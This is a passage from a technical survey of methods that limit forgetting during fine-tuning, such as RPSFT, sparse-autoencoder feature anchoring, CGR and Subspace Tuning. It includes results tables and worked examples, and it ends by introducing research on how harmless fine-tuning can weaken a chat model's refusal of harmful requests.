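Uₖ and Vₖ hold the k strongest output and input directions of the original matrix, whose rows are again neurons. The default settings are k = 768 and λ = 1. The penalty applies to the part of the update that maps these input directions to these output directions, the same block that the printed OSFT formula removes. The penalty is zero when k = 0 and becomes L2SP's penalty on all weight changes when k is at its maximum.

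RPSFT's rationale is a simplified version of the curvature argument behind CrispEdit. If the model already does well on some ability, the gradient of that ability's loss is close to zero, so the damage from an update depends mainly on curvature. Estimating curvature for every weight takes a lot of computation, so RPSFT uses the leading singular block as a proxy. In the first attention layer of three models, a block with about 5% of the entries accounted for about 20% of the squared gradient, a rough measure of curvature. By this measure, the block is about four times as sensitive as an average block of its size, but about 80% of the sensitivity lies outside it.

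The tests used three instruction-tuned models and a mathematics dataset from the same source as PEFT-Arena's. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, then the average on six tests of other abilities, including knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | RPSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 / 41.6 | 25.7 / 43.3 | 26.0 / 43.4 |
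| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 / 54.1 | 37.8 / 52.7 | 39.2 / 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 / 47.3 | 25.7 / 41.1 | 26.9 / 42.8 |

RPSFT was slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons. It prevented about half of the loss on the 7B Qwen model and a quarter on the 3B one, while Llama had no loss to prevent. It gave almost no protection to either Qwen model's safety score. On the 3B model, that score fell from 65.9 to 60.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 60.8 with RPSFT. RPSFT used 6% more computing time and about 60% more peak memory. A further round of reinforcement learning raised all three models' average on other abilities after either kind of fine-tuning, and the RPSFT versions finished 1.1 to 1.4 points ahead.

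RPSFT had a much less favourable result in one outside application. In *TriCLE*, Gupta, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to classify aircraft. Their version of RPSFT reached 55.0% accuracy on aircraft, against 63.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 90.2% on unrelated science questions, against 89.6%. But the penalty in their paper covers everything outside the leading block, whereas the original penalty covers the leading block itself. If their code matches the printed formula, they tested a different method that restricts nearly all of the update.

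### Can rotation be both safe and harmful?

"Rotation" refers to different comparisons in OFT and RPSFT. OFT rotates all of a layer's neurons together, which preserves their positions relative to one another. RPSFT compares the new weights with the original input and output directions, which don't rotate with the neurons. In the two-neuron example, the 53° rotation preserves the angle between the neurons but weakens the link from the strongest input direction to the strongest output direction from 3 to 1.8. With k = 1, the RPSFT penalty for this change would be 1.2² = 1.44. Lengthening the second neuron from 1 to 6 instead would add no RPSFT penalty, but OFT doesn't allow it.

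RPSFT doesn't penalise all rotation equally either. Turning both neurons by 10° changes the weights by a total squared distance of 0.304. The penalty counts only 0.002 of this with k = 1, but all of it with k = 2, when both directions are inside the block. The penalty therefore strongly resists rotation among protected directions, but barely resists the start of a rotation from a protected direction towards an unprotected one. RPSFT's reported reduction in rotation includes measurements on up to the 512 strongest directions, all well inside the protected 768.

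Neither study tests the other's method, and their results are hard to compare. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's general ability by 12.74 points in PEFT-Arena and by 1.4 points in the RPSFT experiments, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the model and used different tests. Still, the results are compatible. Turning an OFT model partway back towards its original weights restored its general ability, as one would expect if large rotations do harm. This doesn't prove that rotation is the cause, because turning the neurons back also brings the layer's outputs closer to the original in every other respect, and RPSFT penalizes changes in strength as well as rotation.

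## Can individual named features be held in place?

The methods so far take their protected directions from singular vectors or covariance matrices, and most of those directions have no known meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a more specific choice, because researchers can often name its latents and penalize changes to only some of them. To compute the penalty, they freeze an SAE trained on the original model and pass the activations of the model being fine-tuned through it at each training step. The model doesn't need the SAE after fine-tuning.

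### Penalising new features

SAE-FT, the method that Morelli and colleagues tested on CLIP, lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the features an image already has, but discourages it from activating others. Let r₀ and r be the original and current activations for an image, s₀ and s the corresponding SAE latents, and D the decoder matrix. SAE-FT adds two terms to the task loss:

λ₁‖(r − r₀) − D(s − s₀)‖² + (λ₂/p) Σ |sₖ|

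The sum covers only those of the p latents that were zero for this image in the original model.

The second term lets fine-tuning change the relative strengths of latents that are already active. The original model mistook one photograph of a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest latent for that image was one for schooners, and a latent for pirate ships was weaker. SAE-FT reversed their order. The reversal adds nothing to the second term because both latents were already active, whereas activating an unrelated latent would add to it. The SAE keeps exactly 16 latents per image, so each new latent has to replace an old one, and a penalty on additions also discourages removals. But the term doesn't preserve any feature's strength. A feature can fade almost to nothing and then drop out with little penalty if the latent that replaces it is also weak.

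Morelli and colleagues describe the first term as keeping the change within the span of the dictionary. That would be no restriction at all if the dictionary's 2,048 directions span the whole 512-dimensional space, as they almost certainly do. Rearranging the term makes its effect clearer:

(r − r₀) − D(s − s₀) = (r − Ds) − (r₀ − Ds₀)

Each bracket on the right is the SAE's reconstruction error, so the term penalises any change in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. In the original model, that part accounts for 22% of the variance. SAE-FT therefore combines a penalty on features with an ordinary anchor on the rest of the activation.

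The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The last column is the average accuracy over four shifted test sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and photographs that are unusually hard to classify.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 81.7% | 64.4% |
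| Penalty on squared activation change | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT beat the plain activation penalty by 0.1 points on each measure, which is about how much its results varied between training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal. The two methods also tied on satellite images. On animals photographed by wildlife cameras in new locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the plain penalty 34.7 on a measure that weights all species equally. The original model did very poorly on that task, so it probably needed larger changes than a penalty on the whole activation allows.

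The SAE also adds settings that a plain penalty doesn't have, such as the number of latents active per image. Raising that number from 16 to 32 lowered accuracy on the hard photographs from 52.6% to 46.3%, not far above the 44.5% of full fine-tuning, although retuning the penalty might have recovered some of the loss. SAE-FT needed only about 5% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning. Its main benefit over the plain penalty is control over which features change, but that control did little for accuracy on most of these tests.

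### Confining the update and anchoring the features

*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), which treats two separate groups of features differently. Both groups come from one SAE at one layer. The *task set* contains features that strongly affect the loss on the new task, and the *retention set* contains other features that are often active on the same inputs. For CLIP, each set has 128 features. CGR adds two penalties to the training of a LoRA or similar adapter.

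The *confine term* acts on the weights:

λ_c‖(I − UUᵀ)ΔW‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the task features' decoder directions. The left projector I − UUᵀ picks out the part of the update that writes outside those directions, and the penalty applies to that part. OPLoRA blocks a limited set of directions and leaves all others free, whereas CGR leaves at most 128 free and penalises writing to the rest.

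The *anchor term* acts on the activations. For each retained feature j, CGR computes the read-out fⱼ(h) = ReLU(wⱼ·h + bⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's row in the SAE's encoder. It then penalises the squared change in these read-outs, averaged over the training inputs:

λ_a · average of Σⱼ (fⱼ(h) − fⱼ(h₀))²

Here h₀ and h are the original and current activations. This is the same kind of penalty as LDIFS, but it applies to 128 chosen numbers instead of the whole activation.

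A two-dimensional example shows why the confine term isn't enough. Suppose the only task direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE reads one retained feature along w = (1, 0). An update that adds u to the activation stays inside the task subspace, so the confine term is zero, but the retained feature's read-out rises by u·w = 0.6. If the update is ten times as large, the read-out rises by 6 and the confine term is still zero. The anchor isn't enough by itself either, because it doesn't penalize changes along (0, 1), which may damage features outside the retention set.

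Kowsar and colleagues derive bounds on the retained features' drift for a simplified case, in which training changes only the last matrix before the SAE. The matrix's input x stays fixed, so changing the matrix by ΔW changes the activation by ΔWx. Let the rows of W_ret be the retained features' encoder directions. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the average squared drift is at most the average of ‖W_ret ΔWx‖². If a feature is active on an input both before and after the update, the ReLU has no effect and the feature's drift equals its entry of W_ret ΔWx. Counting only the squared drift from these cases therefore gives a lower bound on the average.

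Suppose the update in the example adds u on every input, and the retained feature is active on half of them. The average squared drift is then at least 0.18 (half of 0.6²) and at most 0.36. Doubling the size of the update quadruples both bounds.

Kowsar and colleagues' bounds support the conclusion that confining the update to the task subspace can't control this drift, but not their broader conclusion that no constraint on a weight subspace can. The upper bound is zero whenever W_ret ΔW = 0, which is itself a constraint on the weights, and a left projector could impose it exactly. In a real model, however, training also changes earlier layers and therefore x. The anchor has the practical advantage of measuring the resulting activations directly, whichever layer caused the change.

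The bounds also don't apply to accuracy. The evidence that this drift matters is correlational. Across training runs, the more the retained features drifted, the lower the model's accuracy on unrelated images, with correlations of −0.63 after training on aircraft, −0.70 on birds and −0.87 on textures.

### What CGR preserved and what it cost

Kowsar and colleagues added CGR to six existing adapters. LoRA-Null starts the adapter in directions that calibration inputs don't use, CorDA chooses its starting directions from the weights and the covariance of the inputs, and SAILS starts from SAE directions. AdaptFormer trains a small extra network beside each feed-forward part. They fine-tuned CLIP on ten image tasks and measured retention as its average accuracy on four unrelated sets of photographs. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, then measured retention on trivia questions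 (TriviaQA) and answer quality on MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the score without CGR, then with it.

| Adapter | CLIP retention | TriviaQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.6% | 61.5% | – |
| LoRA | 74.1% / 80.2% | 27.6% / 43.5% | 5.8 / 6.2 |
| OPLoRA | 74.4% / 80.8% | 40.2% / 51.1% | 5.7 / 5.6 |
| LoRA-Null | 79.6% / 81.7% | 47.0% / 55.9% | 3.5 / 3.3 |
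| CorDA | 76.6% / 79.8% | 40.5% / 45.7% | 5.3 / 5.3 |
| SAILS | 72.7% / 79.8% | 32.0% / 42.9% | 5.8 / 5.7 |
| AdaptFormer | 78.6% / 81.4% | 38.1% / 59.4% | 5.0 / 4.4 |

CGR improved CLIP's retention in all 60 combinations of task and adapter. With LoRA it prevented about 70% of the average loss, and average accuracy on the new tasks rose from 76.3% to 77.1%. In three tasks where Kowsar and colleagues tracked drift during training, the retained features drifted from their original values by roughly 0.06 to 0.09 without CGR and by about 0.01 with it.

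Adding CGR lowered accuracy on some of the new tasks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, LoRA's accuracy dropped from 89.4% to 85.8%, and the other five adapters lost between 2.7 and 4.1 points. All six also lost accuracy on a task about the orientation of simple drawn shapes, though by less than two points. Kowsar and colleagues name these two tasks as the exceptions, but accuracy on satellite images also fell with every adapter, by up to 2.3 points. CGR evidently suits new tasks that resemble those CLIP already does well.

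For Llama, CGR with LoRA recovered nearly half of the loss on TriviaQA. LoRA alone didn't lower the model's scores on the other two question-answering tests, so they provide weaker evidence of retained knowledge. CGR raised one of those scores by 0.9 points and left the other unchanged. The largest recovery on TriviaQA came with AdaptFormer, but its MT-Bench score fell from 5.0 to 4.4, so part of that recovery may reflect less learning. The MT-Bench scores come from a single run per method, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

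### Are both terms needed?

To separate the two terms, Kowsar and colleagues trained CLIP with LoRA on aircraft and on birds, the two tasks that caused the most forgetting. The table gives accuracy on the new task, then accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the original model scored 78.2%. The hard projection forces the whole update into the task subspace.

| Constraint | Aircraft: new task / retention | Birds: new task / retention |
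|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 53.1% | 74.6% / 59.5% |
| Hard projection | 57.5% / 43.8% | 74.1% / 57.5% |
| Hard projection and anchor | 58.4% / 63.8% | 75.2% / 69.4% |
| Confine term | 59.8% / 66.3% | 75.6% / 66.9% |
| Anchor term | 59.2% / 66.2% | 75.6% / 70.6% |
| Confine and anchor terms | 60.1% / 72.0% | 76.4% / 73.2% |

Either soft term alone prevented about half of the forgetting on aircraft, and the two together prevented three quarters. On birds, the anchor accounted for most of the reduction in forgetting. The confine term's success on its own is consistent with the bounds, which show only that the term alone gives no guarantee.

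Surprisingly, the hard projection retained less than ordinary LoRA. It may force larger changes inside the task subspace, which also move retained features. The worked example suggests how a soft constraint could move them less. Suppose the task requires the activation to move by 1 along u. If the update must stay in the task subspace, the only possible change is (0.6, 0.8), and the retained feature moves by 0.6. With soft confine and anchor terms of equal weight, the change that meets the requirement with the smallest total penalty is about (0.37, 0.98). It extends 0.29 outside the task subspace but moves the retained feature by only 0.37.

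But another result suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Kowsar and colleagues prove that as λ_c grows, the part of the update outside the task subspace shrinks in proportion to 1/λ_c, provided the task's gradient outside that subspace stays bounded. A very strong confine term should therefore behave like a hard projection. When they raised λ_c from 0.03 to 1, the share of the update outside the subspace fell from 26% to almost zero. Yet retention on aircraft was still 70.9% at the strongest setting, compared with 63.8% for the hard projection with the same anchor. Most of the gap must have some other cause, perhaps in how the hard projection affected training.

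### Keeping a feature below a threshold

A penalty can also weaken a feature. Multilingual models sometimes insert words from the wrong language, such as Chinese in the middle of a Thai answer. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features specific to Chinese grow stronger just before such a switch. Subtracting the Chinese feature's direction from the activation at that point made the switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect.

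Their training method therefore adds a one-sided penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For text in any language other than the unwanted one, the penalty is

λ Σₛ ReLU(fₛ(x) − α)

where fₛ(x) is the value of an unwanted-language feature before the SAE applies its own ReLU, and α is an average of such values that Deng and colleagues estimate beforehand. Suppose α = −1. A value of 0.5 then costs 1.5, a value of −0.5 costs 0.5, and a value of −2 costs nothing. With a threshold of zero, the penalty would ignore the second case. This difference mattered in practice. After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger of two training sets, Gemma-2-2B switched to Russian in 0.57% of answers. With a threshold of zero the rate was 0.90%, and with the estimated average it was 0.22%.

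Deng and colleagues tested five models, three unwanted languages and two sizes of training set. Their method cut switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 combinations, and in 28 it had the lowest rate of the four methods they compared. The largest reduction was for Gemma-2-2B switching to Korean, from 3.45% to 0.73%. A penalty on the probabilities of Korean tokens reduced the rate only to 1.18%, so acting on the internal feature had some advantage over acting on the output. Ordinary fine-tuning already gave a rate below 1.2% in every other combination, so the absolute reductions there were small.

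The penalty had modest side effects on other abilities. Scores on seven multilingual benchmarks ranged from 2.9 points lower to 4.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Because this compares only fine-tuned models, it shows that the penalty did little additional damage, but not how much the models had forgotten.

Applying the penalty at several layers worked better than applying it at one. Earlier layers can also represent the unwanted language, and later layers may add back what a penalty at a single layer removes.

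### When the dictionary no longer fits

All three methods depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. The SAE that CGR used for CLIP explained 87% of the variance on one set of everyday photographs but only 23% on the drawn shapes. An anchor on latents barely constrains whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and CGR has no equivalent of SAE-FT's residual term. But reconstruction quality alone doesn't predict where CGR will reduce accuracy. The SAE explained 66% of the variance on aircraft and 67% on house numbers, yet CGR reduced accuracy only on the house numbers.

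An SAE that fits the original model can also misread the fine-tuned one. Suppose the original model encodes a feature along (1, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (0.6, 0.8) while adjusting every later computation to match. At strength 2, the activation is now (1.2, 1.6), and the frozen encoder reads 1.2 instead of 2. The anchor penalises this change even though the model still uses the feature as before. If another feature then adds 0.8 along (1, 0), the reading returns to 2 and the penalty falls to zero, even though the reading no longer measures the named feature.

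This misfit can develop quickly when fine-tuning is unconstrained. In Chopra's run on MultiNLI, the cosine between the original and fine-tuned latents at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples. A penalty during training can slow this by pulling the activations back towards values that the frozen SAE still fits. But on CLIP, the plain activation penalty preserved the original SAE's fit at least as well as SAE-FT did, so limiting how far the activations move overall may do more to keep the dictionary valid than targeting particular features.

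Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, measured how a frozen SAE's reconstruction changes over five rounds of further training. In each round, one copy of a model trained on text it had generated, and a control copy trained on the same amount of real text. This is harsher than most fine-tuning. By the end, Gemma-2-2B's perplexity on real text was 1.46 times that of its control. Relative to the control, the frozen SAE's reconstruction worsened barely at layer 5, moderately at layer 12 and greatly at layer 19. A penalty based on a frozen SAE is therefore most exposed to this degradation at a late layer.

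Gupte and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of an outdated dictionary, using a simplified autoencoder that just projects activations onto their k leading directions. If C is the covariance of the current activations, P₀ projects onto the old leading directions and P onto the current ones, the extra reconstruction error is

S = tr[(P − P₀)C]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose k = 1 and the old leading direction is (1, 0), but the activations now have a variance of 9 along (0.8, 0.6) and 1 perpendicular to it. The best current projector leaves an error of 1, and the old one leaves 3.88, so S = 2.88. Updating the dictionary removes exactly this part of the error.

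Updating an SAE doesn't necessarily preserve its individual features. When Gupte and colleagues trained each SAE further on the changed model's activations, most of the extra reconstruction error disappeared. But in Pythia-160M, a small language model, classifiers limited to the few most informative latents still did worse than in the control. Classifiers using all the latents did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but had spread across more latents. In Gemma-2-2B, there was no consistent loss of this kind after updating the SAE.

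The simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen, because its reconstruction error depends only on the subspace that its directions span. Suppose one latent reads a feature of strength 2 along (1, 0), and a second reads along (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction perfect, but the feature now appears in both latents with strength 1.41. This is a serious difficulty for a penalty on named features, because updating the SAE during fine-tuning could restore its fit while changing what each latent means. The original read-outs would then be the wrong targets for the anchor.

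A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for both models, with a direction for each feature in each model, so there is no need to match two separate dictionaries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to track how features shift or emerge during fine-tuning. Because a crosscoder needs activations from the fine-tuned model, it is better suited to checking afterwards whether a feature stayed in place than to holding it there during training.

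## How much does the choice of what to protect matter?

A projector or a penalty protects only the directions or features that researchers have selected. Researchers use several rules to select them, and a few experiments have changed the rule while keeping the rest of the method the same.

### Selection rules and what they assume

OPLoRA and OSFT use the *weight rule*, which protects the leading singular directions. These are the k perpendicular input directions v with the largest ‖W₀v‖. The rule is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend most on the directions its weights amplify most. In support, Xiong and Xie measured how closely LoRA updates align with these directions and found that the two variants of their own method, which avoids the leading directions, forgot the least.

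The *variance rule*, which Fora uses for its input directions, protects the leading eigenvectors of the calibration activations' covariance matrix, C = XXᵀ. The rule assumes that an ability relies on the directions in which its activations are largest. Since the formula doesn't subtract the mean, a leading direction may just be the direction of the average activation, which many kinds of text could share.

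The *difference of means* compares two kinds of prompt, A and B:

v = (mean activation on A) − (mean activation on B)

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) describes this as the classical way to construct a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. The method requires labelled prompts, such as true and false statements, and assumes that the property of interest shifts the average activation. If the prompts also differ in length or topic, v will include those differences.

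These three rules can select entirely different directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its three input coordinates by 3, 1 and 1. The activations are (0, 2, 0.1) and (0, −2, 0.1) for prompts of kind A, and (0, 2, −0.1) and (0, −2, −0.1) for kind B. The weight rule selects the first coordinate, which is zero in all four activations. The variance rule selects the second, which accounts for 99.75% of their total squared length. The difference of means selects the third, the only one that distinguishes A from B.

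CGR, the method of Kowsar and colleagues, uses two rules for SAE features. It chooses the task set, whose directions the update may use freely, by the score

aⱼ = |E Σₜ zⱼ ∂L/∂zⱼ|

where zⱼ is the strength of latent j at token t, L is the loss on the new task and E averages over its inputs. Each product estimates how much of the loss is due to the latent. If zⱼ = 2 and the derivative is −0.3, the product is −0.6, so switching the latent off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the latent fades. Because the absolute value is taken after averaging, a latent that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

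The retention set contains the k features outside the task set with the highest average read-out:

φⱼ = E[(1/T) Σₜ fⱼ(h₀)]

This average also covers only the new task's inputs, each T tokens long. The rule therefore selects features that training is likely to disturb, on the assumption that other abilities need them too.

### Directions from the weights or from the activations

Zhou and Xie compared the weight rule with the variance rule in Fora. They switched off the spectral channel and replaced only the right projector. The table shows how well the model kept the protected ability. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

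| New task / protected ability | Before fine-tuning | No protection | Weight rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS / translation (perplexity) | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| GSM8K / translation (perplexity) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Translation / GSM8K (accuracy) | 49.7% | 47.4% | 47.1% | 48.8% |

The weight rule gave no measurable protection in any setting. The variance rule did better in all five runs of both the first and the third setting, even though it protected only 16 input directions per layer and the weight rule protected 100. Performance on the new task was nearly the same under either rule, apart from a slightly lower translation score in the third setting. Low-rank adapters showed the same pattern on COGS. OPLoRA, which uses the weight rule, had a translation perplexity of 4.54, the same as ordinary LoRA. CorDA, which also uses activations, reached 4.38, as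 did the low-rank version of Fora.

It is less clear that the protected directions were specific to the ability. Zhou and Xie argue that directions from mathematics problems protected mathematics, so the method can't merely be encoding translation. But the mathematics and translation sets might both contain the same few directions, which the model uses for all text. The earlier finding that four directions protected mathematics about as well as sixteen makes this more plausible. Trying to protect mathematics with directions taken from translation would test it. Zhou and Xie plan a comparison with random directions, and another that varies the number of calibration inputs.

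### Protecting almost every direction

The weight rule can work well if the protected set is large enough. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) introduced Subspace Tuning in *Towards Continual Learning*. The method protects the strongest 99% of each matrix's singular directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked solutions in science, finance, pathology and medicine, and measured retention on five general benchmarks. Subspace Tuning lost about one point on average, while OPLoRA and OSFT, with their published settings, lost 18 to 26 points at comparable accuracy on the new tasks. Much of this gap disappeared when OPLoRA also protected 99% of the directions, but OPLoRA still did worse than Subspace Tuning in three of the four domains.

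Here 99% refers to the number of directions, whereas the thresholds described earlier refer to squared length. Protecting 99% of the directions in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix leaves 41 input directions and 41 output directions free, so an update at any one step can set only 1,681 independent numbers out of 16.8 million. The size of the protected set may reconcile this result with Zhou and Xie's. Even a random 99% of directions would contain, on average, 99% of an activation's squared length, while a random 100 out of 4,096 would contain 2.4%. The weight rule therefore covers most of what any ability uses, whether or not large singular values mark important directions. Testing whether the rule itself contributes anything would require comparing a run that leaves the weakest 1% of directions free with one that leaves a random 1% free.

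The method can also recompute the singular directions during training, which makes new directions available for learning. Recomputing them every ten steps raised accuracy on the new tasks to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered retention by another 3 to 5 points. The protected directions are then computed from the current weights and no longer match the original model's.

Some of the advantage over OSFT probably comes from how the two methods apply the projection. In a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Chavan and colleagues projected the gradient before passing it to Adam, and 69% of the resulting weight change still fell outside the permitted part. Projecting Adam's final step instead reduced this to zero. The loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0 without any protection, by 0.72 when they projected the gradient, and by 0.13 when they projected the final step.

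*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) protects activation directions from earlier tasks, choosing how many to protect in each module by how sensitive the old tasks' loss is to them. This did not consistently outperform protecting the same number in every module.

### Which features to anchor

Kowsar and colleagues varied which features they anchored when fine-tuning CLIP on aircraft and on birds. The second column gives the anchored features' share of total sparse autoencoder (SAE) activation on the new task's images. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the original model scored 78.2%. SAE-FD is an existing method that anchors every active feature.

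| Anchored set | Share of activation | Retention after aircraft | Retention after birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 most active off-task features | 53.3% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| 128 random features | 3.6% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| All active features (SAE-FD) | 100% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| All off-task features | 98.3% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| All off-task features except the 128 most active | 45.1% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
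| 128 least active features | under 0.1% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| Whole activation (LDIFS) | – | 64.8% | 67.2% |

The most useful baseline is CGR's confine term without any anchor, which retained 66.3% after fine-tuning on aircraft and 66.9% after fine-tuning on birds. If the confine term stayed on in all these runs, anchoring every off-task feature added almost nothing on aircraft. Anchoring random features gave about half the benefit of anchoring the most active ones.

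Anchoring more features retained less because it spread the penalty more thinly. Kowsar and colleagues call this dilution, but it can occur only if their code averages the penalty over features, and their printed formula sums it. Averaged over roughly 4,000 active features, a penalty of strength 60 puts about as much weight on each feature as a strength of 2 would on a set of 128. The most active 128 retained 69.0% after fine-tuning on aircraft at strength 10, so the 66.6% for all active features is about what one would expect. When they anchored all active features but weighted each by its average activation, retention rose to 73.0% after aircraft and 74.1% after birds, slightly above the selected set. Anchoring many features therefore did not reduce retention as long as the more active ones kept enough weight.

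Penalty strength may also explain part of the gap between the selected and random sets. A very active feature can drift further in absolute terms, so the same setting penalises it more. Protecting the selected features at strength 10 retained about as much as protecting random ones at strength 60, and raising the strength for the selected features to 150 increased retention to about 74% on both tasks. A fairer comparison would tune the strength separately for each set. LDIFS might also do better with a different strength, since it did badly here but prevented all average forgetting in the CLIP experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues.

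To test whether the selected features matter causally, Kowsar and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuned model's activations. Accuracy on unrelated images fell by about ten points, while removing 128 random active features barely changed it. The selected features therefore carry information that the model uses. But on aircraft images they also account for about 15 times as much activation as the random set, so a random set matched by activation would be a better control than one matched by number of features.

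The size of the task set, which fine-tuning was free to change, mattered more than the size of the anchored set. Varying the number of anchored features from 32 to 512 changed retention by at most 2.3 points, with smaller sets doing slightly better. Increasing the task set from 32 features to 512 lowered retention by 8.1 points on aircraft and 5.0 on birds, without improving accuracy on the new task. A larger task set lets the update change more directions and leaves fewer active features available for anchoring. As with Subspace Tuning, the model needed surprisingly few directions to learn the new tasks.

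Choosing features from the data used to test retention did not help either. When Kowsar and colleagues picked the anchored features using CIFAR-100 images, retention on CIFAR-100 was 69.5% after fine-tuning on aircraft and 71.5% after fine-tuning on birds, lower than when they used the new task's images. A likely reason is that the anchor is computed only on the new task's images, where features important for CIFAR-100 may rarely be active. Fora instead computes its projector from examples of the protected ability and applies it to every update, so it can protect directions that the new task's inputs never activate.

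### Does selection matter in a language model?

On Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of features made almost no difference. The model scored 43.5% on TriviaQA when CGR anchored the most active features, 43.4% when it anchored random features and 42.1% when it anchored all active features, compared with 27.6% for LoRA alone. Over three runs, the score with the most active features had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, larger than the differences between the three CGR scores. Averaged over three question-answering tests, anchoring the most active features scored 0.5 points higher than anchoring random ones. Most of that lead came from NQ-Open, one of the two tests on which LoRA alone caused no loss.

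This seriously weakens the case for selecting features by activity in language models. Of the 15.9 points that CGR recovered on TriviaQA, selection accounts for 0.1. Anchoring all active features did nearly as well, although dilution should have made that anchor much weaker. Possibly the confine term produced most of the benefit on Llama and the anchor contributed little. A run with the confine term alone would settle this. For now, the evidence that the choice of features to anchor matters comes from two image tasks, with the penalty's strength held fixed.

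### A representation has to be worth keeping

Every rule above assumes that the original representation is good. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this assumption with 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a number, so the models had to learn the map from the statements alone. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test combined cities from both.

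The models had finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, and most learned the training version of the new task well, with a median accuracy of 89%. On the combined test, however, their accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 scored 20.5% or less, which Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalise. In a separate version of the experiment, adding the correct coordinates to the activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17%, so the improvement came from the coordinates being correct.

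Yang and Park then anchored layer 5's activations to their original values in four models that had reached between 10% and 23% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Two of them rose to between 30% and 40%. The other two, whose seeds had generalised poorly from the start, stayed near chance. Anchoring reduced forgetting of the original distance task in only one of the four, where the average error fell from 435 to 183. A strong anchor to the original activations lowered final accuracy even in two models that generalised fairly well. In those two models, an anchor that periodically reset its target to the current activations raised final accuracy from 25–27% to 31–35%.

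Across all 278 models, the resetting anchor also made it harder to fit the training version of the task, with accuracies from 10% to 86%. Models with poor representations could no longer learn the task by reshaping those representations. Low training accuracy is therefore a useful warning of a problem that high training accuracy had hidden under ordinary fine-tuning. But generalising to a new task differs from retaining an old one, so a representation that is poor for this angle task could still be worth protecting for something else.

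Standard summaries of a representation's geometry barely predicted which models would generalise. A better predictor was how well a linear probe could read the new task's answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This measure correlated at 0.64 with generalisation under the resetting anchor, but the top tenth of models it ranked included only 7 of the 15 that generalised best under ordinary fine-tuning.

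### The choice of layer

Researchers often choose the layer in advance. Kowsar and colleagues anchored layer 8 in CLIP and layer 19 of 32 in Llama, reasoning that features are easiest to read in intermediate layers, and didn't tune either choice. Yang and Park's experiments on Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers, suggest that the best layer can depend on the individual model. They took two copies pretrained with different seeds, taught each one facts about invented people, cities and countries, and then asked questions that required combining two facts.

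Anchoring layer 16, 20 or 22 of the first copy to its own original activations raised accuracy from 28% to between 34% and 42%. The second copy scored 37% without an anchor. Anchoring its layer 16 raised accuracy to between 42% and 47%, but anchoring layer 20 or 22 lowered it to between 31% and 37%. A penalty on those later layers did help when Yang and Park pulled them towards the activations of a better seed instead, which raised the second copy's accuracy to between 48% and 55%.

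## Can refusal of harmful requests be kept while a model learns a new task?

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when every new example is harmless. Researchers usually measure the damage with a *harmful score*, the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a classifier labels unsafe. A defence must keep this score low while still letting the model learn its new task.

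### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

The examples for a new task rarely include refusals, so nothing in the loss preserves refusal. They also train the model to answer, since they pair requests with answers. Each gradient step on these examples also affects responses to harmful requests, in proportion to how much the activations for those requests overlap with those for the examples. If the model was only slightly more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it, it may now answer.

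Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, list other proposed explanations. Safety training may be brittle, or the original model's behavior may be hard to change, and some harmless training examples do much more damage than others.

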